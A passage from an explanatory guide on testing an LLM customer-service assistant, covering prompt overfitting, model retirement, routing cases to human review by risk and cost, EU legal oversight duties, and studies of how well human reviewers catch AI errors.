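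Format matters most when software has to read the answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analyses 140,000 outputs from four models, traces much of the difference in accuracy between formats to whether a program could extract the answer. The shop should count a failed extraction as a failure, even though a researcher may reasonably call it a grading problem. If the shop's code expects the label "refund" and the model writes "the customer would like a refund", the customer doesn't get the refund.

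A simple check is to reword the old prompt three times without changing its meaning and run all the versions. If their scores differ by five points, a five-point gain from the new prompt is weak evidence that the new instructions caused it.

### Fitting a prompt to its tests

A developer who reads the failures, edits the prompt and reruns the same scenarios will usually see the score rise, but some of the gain may apply only to those scenarios. For instance, the developer could fix Mr Osei's scenario by adding "if a vacuum cleaner arrives with a cracked dust box, check the delivery date". The assistant would then pass, but it could still make the same mistake with an iron. *TextReg* (2026) describes this pattern in prompts optimised by software, which grow longer and collect narrow instructions that suit particular examples.

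Choosing the best of several prompts inflates the score even if nobody reads the failures. Suppose ten prompts each have an 85% chance of passing any scenario. On 50 scenarios, the best of the ten will score about 92% on average by luck, but it will average about 85% on new scenarios. Small sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but one beat the other by more than 8 points on 120 new examples.

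The remedy, as with a judge's prompt, is to hold some scenarios back. Developers work with a development set and use the final set only to judge a finished prompt. If the shop has 300 scenarios, it might put 100 into the development set to get quick feedback and keep 200 for the final set to get a more precise result. All variants of one situation have to go into the same set, or the final test will contain near copies of cases the developers have already worked on.

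The shop should log every use of the final set, with the prompt version and the result. If it compares five finished prompts with the old one, it can require a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05 for each, which keeps the overall chance of a false success below 5%. That correction doesn't help once somebody has read the failures and edited the prompt to fix them. The shop should then move those scenarios to the development set and add new ones to the final set.

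A score doesn't always fall on new cases. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes prompts that extract facts from hospital discharge notes. Software refined the prompts on 150 notes, and the researchers tested them once on another 150 after the refinement had finished. This second test showed that agreement between the prompts was almost the same on the new notes.

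### Automatic prompt optimisation

Mitra and Mahmud's tool edits prompts automatically. GPT-5 reads all the questions a smaller model got right and wrong, then rewrites the prompt. The tool tests the new prompt on a second group of questions, the validation set, and shows GPT-5 which answers the edit fixed or broke. After up to three rounds, it normally returns the prompt with the highest validation score.

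The optimised prompt is often better, but its validation score overstates the improvement. On the hearsay questions, one rewritten prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On 49 questions not used in the optimisation, accuracy rose only from 71.4% to 73.5%. Over the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 points on unused questions.

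In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud measured the effect of letting the final test questions leak into prompt revision. An earlier version of the tool scored 73.4% on 64 hearsay questions it had not seen. When they gave it those questions as feedback, it scored 95.3%. A person editing prompts by hand can make the same mistake, but software can process every failure and try a new prompt within minutes, so the test set stops being a fair measure much sooner.

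Optimisation can make a prompt worse. In *MAGE* (2026), an optimiser called GEPA had only 30 training examples. Its prompts scored 34.0% on the test questions, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. Optimisation worked better in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), where the optimiser chose between prompts on 24 tasks. On 500 new tasks about other topics, the agent's score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the 24 tasks, which the researchers attribute to choosing prompts with a small sample and an unreliable judge. The shop can use an optimiser but should always include the original prompt in the final comparison.

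### When the provider changes the model

Many providers let developers pin a model by requesting a dated version instead of a general name. Pinning prevents an unannounced update from changing the assistant, but it works only until the provider retires that version. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and sometimes only two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

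Kim studied public code changes that moved applications off retired models, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed only 40% of these late changes as repairs to a live product, so not all of the applications had broken. Some failures were hard to notice. In one application that identified dog breeds, the error handling hid the missing model, and the application identified every dog as a golden retriever. Developers mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite in only 4.5% of their notes on the changes, though some may have tested without saying so.

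A newer model is usually better on average, but it can be worse at particular tasks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions and instructions, 50 times each, with the same prompts and settings. They counted an item as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. When they randomly shuffled the results between models, they found almost no such changes.

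| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
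| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

On every test, each upgrade improved the results on some items and worsened them on others. Xu and Wu chose tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for these models, so upgrades should change fewer results in an application with mostly easy requests.

The 3.9-point fall in following instructions almost disappears under a looser grader that ignores small formatting differences, so GPT-5.6 Sol was mostly failing to match the required format exactly. Customers reading the shop's replies might never notice, but code that reads a label from the model's output could stop working.

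Xu and Wu also looked at what a tester would have seen with one run per model. Across all their comparisons, 175 items seemed to break. Of those, 87 had reliably become worse and 8 had improved. The single runs missed another 115 items that had reliably become worse. One run of each scenario can therefore show roughly how the total has changed, but it doesn't reliably show which scenarios the new model has broken.

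The shop should rerun its full scenario set when the model changes, and run its most important scenarios several times. INNOQ's *Evals in die CI* (2026), a guide from a German software consultancy, suggests a pass rate of almost 100% for regression tests, the scenarios rerun to check that old faults have not returned. Requiring exactly 100% would sometimes stop a good version because of a chance failure, so it makes sense to repeat a failed scenario before blocking a release, except where the shop has a hard gate.

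### Adapting the prompt to a new model

A prompt that works well with one model may work poorly with its successor. Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the prompt formats that worked well for different models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a company that migrates to a new model about once a year, therefore advises against judging a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. But if a team changes the model and the prompt together, it won't know which one caused a new failure.

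Three test runs solve this. The shop first runs the old model with the old prompt, which it has to do before the shutdown date. Next it runs the new model with the old prompt to see the effect of the model change alone. Finally it adapts the prompt and runs the new model again. Comparing the first and third runs shows whether customers will be better off. Kim found that some new models reject parameters that the old ones accepted, so even the second run may need different settings.

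*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio adapts its prompts to a new model. Its engineers run a set of migration tests, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until every test passes. They then run the regression tests for the existing workload and add any failures to the migration tests. The first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. But repeating until every test passes can also fit the prompts too closely to those tests, so Tursio would still need a final test set that nobody had used while adapting the prompts.

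*AI Assurance* (2026) points out that one request may pass through separate prompts for a safety check, for classifying the request and for writing the answer, and that each needs testing again when its model changes. If the shop's judge also depends on the retiring model, the shop should replace the judge separately and have the old and new judges grade the same stored replies before using the new one to compare assistants.

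## Where human review is needed

The assistant will still make mistakes however carefully the shop chooses its prompt and model, and some will be too serious or too expensive to leave uncorrected. In human review, a person checks, approves or corrects the assistant's output or actions. The shop can't afford to review everything, so it has to decide which conversations need a person and when that person should step in.

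### Four places to put a person

| Role | What the person sees | What the person can change | What the person can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving before an action | The proposed action and whatever evidence the screen shows | The action, before it takes effect | Wrong statements the assistant has already made, and actions that need no approval |
| Taking over a conversation | The conversation so far | Everything from that point on | Earlier errors, and errors in conversations that nobody hands over |
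| Checking a sample afterwards | Complete traces of a few conversations | Future behaviour, and any harm that is still reversible | The original errors, and most of those outside the sample |
| Deciding with the application as adviser | A recommendation, plus the person's own evidence | The whole decision | Gaps in what the application found or chose to include |

An approver can only catch an error if the screen shows the information needed to spot it. When the assistant picked Ms Tan's kettle instead of her coffee machine, it proposed a $45 refund on a real order that was within the return period. Someone who saw only those facts would approve the refund. The screen also has to show her messages and her other recent order.

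Staff take over a conversation only when something triggers it, such as the customer asking for a person, the assistant offering one, or code detecting a word like "shock". If the assistant is confidently wrong and the customer believes it, nothing triggers a takeover. When staff do take over, they inherit any promise the assistant has made, such as a refund by tomorrow.

If a shop reads a random 200 of its 10,000 weekly conversations, it will see about 2% of the failures. That may be enough for mistakes it can fix later, such as a refund that was too small, but not for mistakes that could injure someone.

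An application that only gives advice leaves the most decisions to the person using it. A doctor who reads its recommended follow-up schedule can set a different one. But if the application's summary omits an allergy, the doctor may not know to look for it.

Organisations often combine these roles. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, even the five applications in the Singapore pilot that had no person in the loop had significant human involvement outside their immediate workflow.

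### Grounds for requiring review

Human review is most clearly needed when an application's actions could cause severe or irreversible harm. An application that passes every test required for release can still fail in a case the tests missed, and a person who approves each action can catch the failure before it does harm.

IMDA rates severity by considering whether the application works in a high-stakes field such as health, affects vulnerable people, is used by the public or connects to other systems. The people affected may not be the users, as when a doctor uses a diagnosis tool on a patient. The shop's assistant works in a low-stakes field, but the public uses it, it can pay out money, and it occasionally receives a report of an electric shock.

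IMDA rates a failure as more likely when an application acts without meaningful human oversight, accepts open-ended input or handles complex tasks. Fine-tuning can also make failure more likely by weakening the model's safeguards. The developer's own tests of the model help in estimating the likelihood. IMDA also considers the volume of output, because people with too much to review make more mistakes, even when they are officially in charge. The shop therefore shouldn't lower its risk rating just because someone approves 10,000 outputs a week.

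Human review is also needed because testing can't cover every case. None of the shop's scenarios involves two people who share an account and disagree about a refund, but a member of staff can handle that dispute without having seen one like it before.

Human review is also needed when the automated grader is weak. If the judge model can't reliably detect whether a customer agreed to a refund, a high pass rate on that criterion means little. The shop could have staff confirm each agreement until it has a better check.

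### Legal duties in the EU

Sometimes the law requires human oversight whatever the test results. The EU's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
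- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

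The organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products under Annex I. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, set these later dates because technical standards and national authorities' preparations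 were running late.

Whether a chat application is high-risk depends on what it is used for. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The shop's returns assistant looks like the first kind, but if it began deciding which customers could pay in instalments, the shop would need to reconsider whether the assistant is high-risk.

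Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Mistakenly refusing to refund a $45 kettle probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing a loan can be.

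Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even when a person makes the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered a credit score that the German agency SCHUFA had produced for a lender, which made the final decision. As the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Under UK law, the explicit test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", in the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*. An application that only advises may therefore still fall under these rules if people nearly always follow its advice.

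Article 22 of the GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it in a package separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one. The current Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree on a final text.

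### Routing by estimated risk

For the reasons above, whole categories of request go to staff. For the rest, software can estimate each case's risk and send only the riskiest to a person. Letting a model answer some cases and decline to answer others is called selective prediction.

Let u be a risk score for a case, and suppose the application proceeds on its own only when u is no higher than a threshold τ. Two quantities describe the result:

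coverage = cases with u ≤ τ / all cases

selective risk = errors among cases with u ≤ τ / cases with u ≤ τ

Lowering τ reduces coverage and, if the score is informative, selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve, often written AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so lower is better. A random score gives a flat line, because the cases it accepts contain the same share of errors as the cases it rejects.

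*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) gives three points on such a curve. The model answered 89 of 1,218 test prompts incorrectly, an error rate of 7.3%. The most confident 80% of its answers contained 25 errors, a rate of 2.6%, and the most confident 35% contained none. A reviewer who checked only the least confident fifth would see 64 of the 89 errors, and about one in four of the answers they checked would be wrong.

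Sending a case to a person helps only if the person does better than the model. Learning to defer trains the routing rule to account for this, using records of how both the model and the reviewer did on the same cases. The same study used a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, in place of a human reviewer. Gemma was right on only 37 of the 89 prompts that the small model got wrong, so even a perfect routing rule could have raised accuracy only from 92.7% to 95.7%. Deferring every prompt would have lowered it to 87.5%. At the shop, staff can easily see which order a customer means, but they may disagree with each other as often as the assistant errs about whether a whistling kettle is faulty. Deferring the kettle cases would gain little until the shop settled its policy.

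Sometimes another step is better than human review. *RADE* (2026) lists alternatives such as asking for missing information, fetching another source, calling a stronger model or blocking an irreversible action. If the assistant doesn't know which order Ms Tan means, it should ask her before it asks a member of staff.

### Does a model's confidence reveal its mistakes?

The simplest risk score is the model's own confidence, but it is much more reliable for some models than for others. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 questions each and asked whether they would keep or withdraw each answer, and whether they would bet on it. For the 14 models whose replies passed a validity check, keeping only the most confident 70% of answers raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well, with 92.7%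 accuracy on all its answers and 98.7% on the most confident 30%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence was useless for routing answers to human review. It kept 96.6% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew. DeepSeek-R1's confidence signal was inverted. Its accuracy was 85.3% overall but only 11.3% on the tenth of answers with the highest apparent confidence. Software could reverse such a signal, but only after someone had checked it against the correct answers.

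A model's confidence can be a good guide on average and still fail on some types of question. Sonnet 4.6's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on one of the six types and no better than chance on another. So even if a model's confidence is reliable elsewhere, the shop can't assume it will be reliable for refunds. The study covers only one set of questions and one way of asking for confidence, so it doesn't show how the models would rank on other jobs.

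Errors that a judge model makes with high confidence are the hardest to route to human review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined verdicts in which a judge model was at least 90% confident. On the benchmark JudgeBench, GPT-4.1 was wrong in 36 of its 162 such verdicts, or 22%. The specialised judge JEV was wrong in 9 of its 138. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 was at least 90% confident in more than half of its wrong verdicts, so a rule that sent only less confident verdicts to human review would have missed those errors.

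Asking a model to check its own answers can help, but how much varies with the type of question. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on small open models. On science questions, 27.1% of Qwen-7B's most confident 80% of answers were wrong when confidence was measured by self-check, compared with 36.9% when it was measured by the average probability of the answer's tokens. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was smaller (39.5% compared with 44.4%), and the sum of the token log-probabilities did better than the self-check.

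Adjusting a score against known outcomes seems more promising. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), where accepted cases had to be 95% accurate, almost none could skip review based on an LLM's raw probability, but 42% could with a separately calibrated score. The shop could start with facts that code can read from the trace, such as a tool error, several recent orders or a deadline within two days. It should then plot a risk-coverage curve on its own labelled conversations before relying on any score.

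### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods choose the threshold to limit the error rate among accepted cases. The developer sets the limit, for example 10%, and takes a sample of labelled cases, called the calibration set. The software then looks for the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate in the sample below the limit, with a margin that depends on the sample's size.

The usual guarantee is that, averaged over many repetitions of drawing a calibration set and then a new case, no more than 10% of accepted answers will be wrong. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is poorly calibrated, though the software accepts fewer cases when the score is poor. The guarantee assumes that the labels are right and that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. If the shop starts selling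 a new brand of vacuum cleaner or changes the model its software uses, the cases may no longer be exchangeable. The 10% limit is also an average across accepted cases, so the error rate could be much higher for customers who write poor English.

Such methods can leave many verdicts for people to review. *SCOPE* (2026) used one to decide when to accept a judge model's choice between two chatbot answers. With an error limit of 10%, it accepted about 25% of verdicts from a small Qwen model and 50% to 54% from three larger models. An earlier method, Trust-or-Escalate, accepted only 17% to 23%, partly because it puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate, which is stricter than a limit on the average. Its confidence score also had only three levels, so it could do little more than accept the verdicts on which all its simulated annotators agreed.

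More labels also help. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, the median share of cases sent for a second opinion fell from 32% with 96 labelled items to 13% with 384. All the samples came from the same pool of benchmark questions, so this doesn't show how well a threshold would work on different questions.

### When a review pays for itself

Any of these scores still needs a threshold, and the shop can work one out from costs. Let p be the chance that the assistant is wrong in a given case, L the cost of the error, d the chance that a reviewer catches it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected cost is p × L. With one, the shop pays c and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is

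c + p × (1 − d) × L

The review is worthwhile when this is less than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves

p × L × d > c

If an error costs $150, a review costs $4 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the shop should review cases where the probability of an error is above 4 / (150 × 0.7), or 3.8%.

The earlier test results can supply rough values of p for three kinds of conversation:

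| Kind of request | Conversations a week | Chance of error | Expected saving per review | After the $4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,500 | 2% | $2.10 | −$1.90 |
| Several orders, or close to the deadline | 1,400 | 12% | $12.60 | +$8.60 |
| Tool errors and contradictory messages | 100 | 30% | $31.50 | +$27.50 |

Reviewing the last two groups would save about $14,800 a week after costs and prevent about 139 of the 368 expected failures. Reviewing the routine group as well would prevent another 119 failures but cost $16,150 more than it saved. This cost estimate is uncertain because the routine group's 2% failure rate comes from a single failure in 50 scenarios, and the upper bound on the rate is 9.1%. The shop should test more routine scenarios before deciding to leave them unreviewed.

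The threshold falls as L rises. It is 12.7% for a $45 mistake, but about 0.03% if wrong advice about an electric shock costs $20,000 on average. In practice, that means reviewing every such case. L should include the customer's losses as well as the shop's, or the rule will let through more of the mistakes that only customers pay for.

When a reviewer checks after the event, d is the chance that they notice the error and can still undo it, so it may be close to zero for irreversible harm. Real reviewers can also catch fewer errors than the 70% assumed here. If they catch 35%, the threshold doubles to 7.6%.

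The rule leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct results and each mistake costs $50, a review costs about $1 more and the threshold rises to 4.7%. *RADE* proposes a fuller calculation that includes the costs of the first answer, retries, human reviews and each kind of failure, weighted by how often they occur. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) combines a confidence estimate with the value of each outcome to decide when a model should abstain.

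The value of p has to be a measured error rate. If the assistant's confidence score is 97% but 10% of such cases are wrong, p is 10%. A score that only ranks cases correctly is enough for choosing the riskiest 15%, but applying the cost rule requires the measured error rate at each level of the score.

### The reviewers' workload

The two groups worth reviewing make up 15% of conversations. If each review takes three minutes, the weekly workload is

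10,000 × 0.15 × 3 minutes = 4,500 minutes = 75 hours

That is about two full-time jobs, compared with 500 hours for reviewing everything. But customers don't arrive evenly. If the shop promises approval within minutes at any time of day, somebody has to be available all 168 hours of the week, even if they spend much of the night waiting. Letting overnight refund requests wait until morning would be cheaper, as long as reports of injury or fire still reach someone immediately.

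The workload can also grow without any change to the threshold. If conversations with several orders or a close deadline doubled to 28% of the total after a holiday sale, the shop would need 145 hours of review a week. If reviewers had only 75 hours, they would have about a minute and a half per case and would probably catch fewer errors. When there isn't enough time, the shop should rank cases by p × L × d and review the highest first. With 50 hours a week, it could review the 100 conversations with tool errors or contradictory messages and the 900 others with the highest p × L × d.

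## How well human reviewers catch errors

The cost rule for human review assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of the errors they see, but that figure is untested. Reviewers are part of the system, so the shop should measure their failure rate as it would the assistant's.

### The errors that remain after review

Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers are wrong, 80% of the wrong answers reach a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 70% of those. The share that still goes out wrong is

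5% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 2.2%

Review has removed a little more than half of the errors. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 1% of all answers wrong, because a fifth of the wrong answers are never sent to a reviewer.

Reviewers also spoil some correct answers, for instance by changing a refund that was right. Let e be the assistant's error rate, a the share of wrong answers that reach a reviewer and d the share of those that the reviewer catches. Let b be the share of correct answers that reach a reviewer and s the share of those that the reviewer spoils. Then

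final error rate = e × (1 − a × d) + (1 − e) × b × s

If 30% of correct answers go to review and reviewers spoil 2% of them, a week of 10,000 conversations looks like this:

| Assistant's answer | Conversations | Reach a reviewer | Reviewer changes the result | Go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | 400 | 280 corrected | 220 |
| Right | 9,500 | 2,850 | 57 spoiled | 57 |

The final error rate is 2.8%. The 57 spoiled answers matter little while the assistant makes 500 mistakes a week. If a better model cut the assistant's mistakes to 50, the same reviewers would fix 28 of them and spoil about 60 correct answers, so customers would get 82 wrong answers instead of 50. Review can still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it adds, but the shop would have to check whether they are.

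### Automation bias

People who review a machine's work tend to accept its suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it in radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

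The system was simulated, and few real products are wrong 30% of the time. But an assistant that is right in 95% of cases builds trust the same way those first ten mammograms did.

A study by Biro and colleagues is closer to the shop's situation. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

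If the shop's reviewers caught 30% of errors, as these physicians roughly did, the final error rate would be 3.8% instead of 2.2%, before counting spoiled answers. The physicians' catch rate is imprecise because it is based on only four errors and 20 people, and physicians may take more care with real patients. Still, the result suggests that a 70% catch rate is optimistic for someone who skims fluent drafts.

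### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Training doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

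Physicians who were offered correct recommendations on all six cases scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty recommendations on three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because that gap is averaged over all six cases, the loss on the three faulty ones was about 28 points if the correct recommendations helped both groups equally. Viewing the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

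The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the gap came from bad advice misleading physicians and how much from the lack of good advice. An earlier randomised study of 457 clinicians, summarised in *From model failure to system harm*, provides some evidence that bad advice can mislead clinicians. A systematically biased AI system lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce this effect.

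Reviewers differ in how much they defer to AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported less trust in them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgement. Specialists who can check an answer at a glance may have less need to defer. The pilot's results are also a reason not to measure automation bias with a questionnaire, since people can doubt a recommendation and still accept it.

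A low overall rate of harm can also hide how often reviewers are misled when the AI is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial of image-reading AI, wrong predictions led pathologists into an error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so its mistakes misled pathologists 10% of the time. The 0.2% rate describes the harm at the model's current accuracy, so the 10% rate gives a better idea of what would happen if the model got worse.

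### Are people and AI better together?

A reviewed system should do better than the person or the AI alone, or a company could save money by using just one of them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this on 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

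The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, the combination did slightly better than the best single performer (g = 0.19), but the gain could be due to chance. Approving or rejecting a refund is a decision task, while editing a draft reply is closer to creation.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI beat people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

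| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

More than 95% of these systems left the final decision to a person, so the results apply directly to human review. However, the experiments ended in mid-2023, and many used laboratory tasks with paid volunteers. Later trials with LLMs show a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians using conventional resources.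 Newer models are better than people at more tasks, so a reviewer is more likely to lower accuracy.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, in which people and AI models did not influence each other's answers. Groups that included both were more accurate than people or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. Some of that advantage disappears when a reviewer has already read the model's answer, because the reviewer is then more likely to repeat its mistakes.

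### When the machine reviews the person

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles by having an LLM called AI Consult check its clinicians' notes in the background. The clinicians make the decisions. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

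*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where Penda had given a tool called AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The paper's figures imply that, by the raters' strict standard, about 49% of visits in that group had a treatment error, compared with about 57% in the other group. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

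On its own, the software made little difference at first. Penda also ran it silently for clinicians without access, in what is called shadow mode, to see which alerts they would have received. In the first weeks, both groups left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed each of them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the other. The group that saw the alerts made 4% fewer treatment errors than the other in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% fewer afterwards.

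Fewer documented errors didn't lead to a clear benefit for patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes in a later trial at Penda, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians assigned at random. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a modest benefit is possible but unproven. Clinicians with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often, and the researchers found no sign that it caused serious harm.

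Experts also examined 1,000 red alerts from this trial. They considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's response to the advice was unjustified. Unlike reviewers with automation bias, these clinicians trusted the tool too little, perhaps because they had formed their own view before the alert appeared. The later trial also added no incentives to use the tool.

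### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laws often require a person to oversee an automated decision. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that people mostly can't, because they accept bad recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. He also argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work creates a false sense of security. Agencies can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, and when the algorithm causes harm, that person gets the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

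The shop could easily do the same. Suppose an employee approves the refund for Ms Tan's kettle on a screen that shows only the amount and the return deadline. If the manager treats this as the employee's mistake, nobody will fix the screen or the assistant, and the next reviewer will approve the same error.

Green wants to shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works before using it. The public would get to review that case. In a comment to the Financial Times, summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green adds that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

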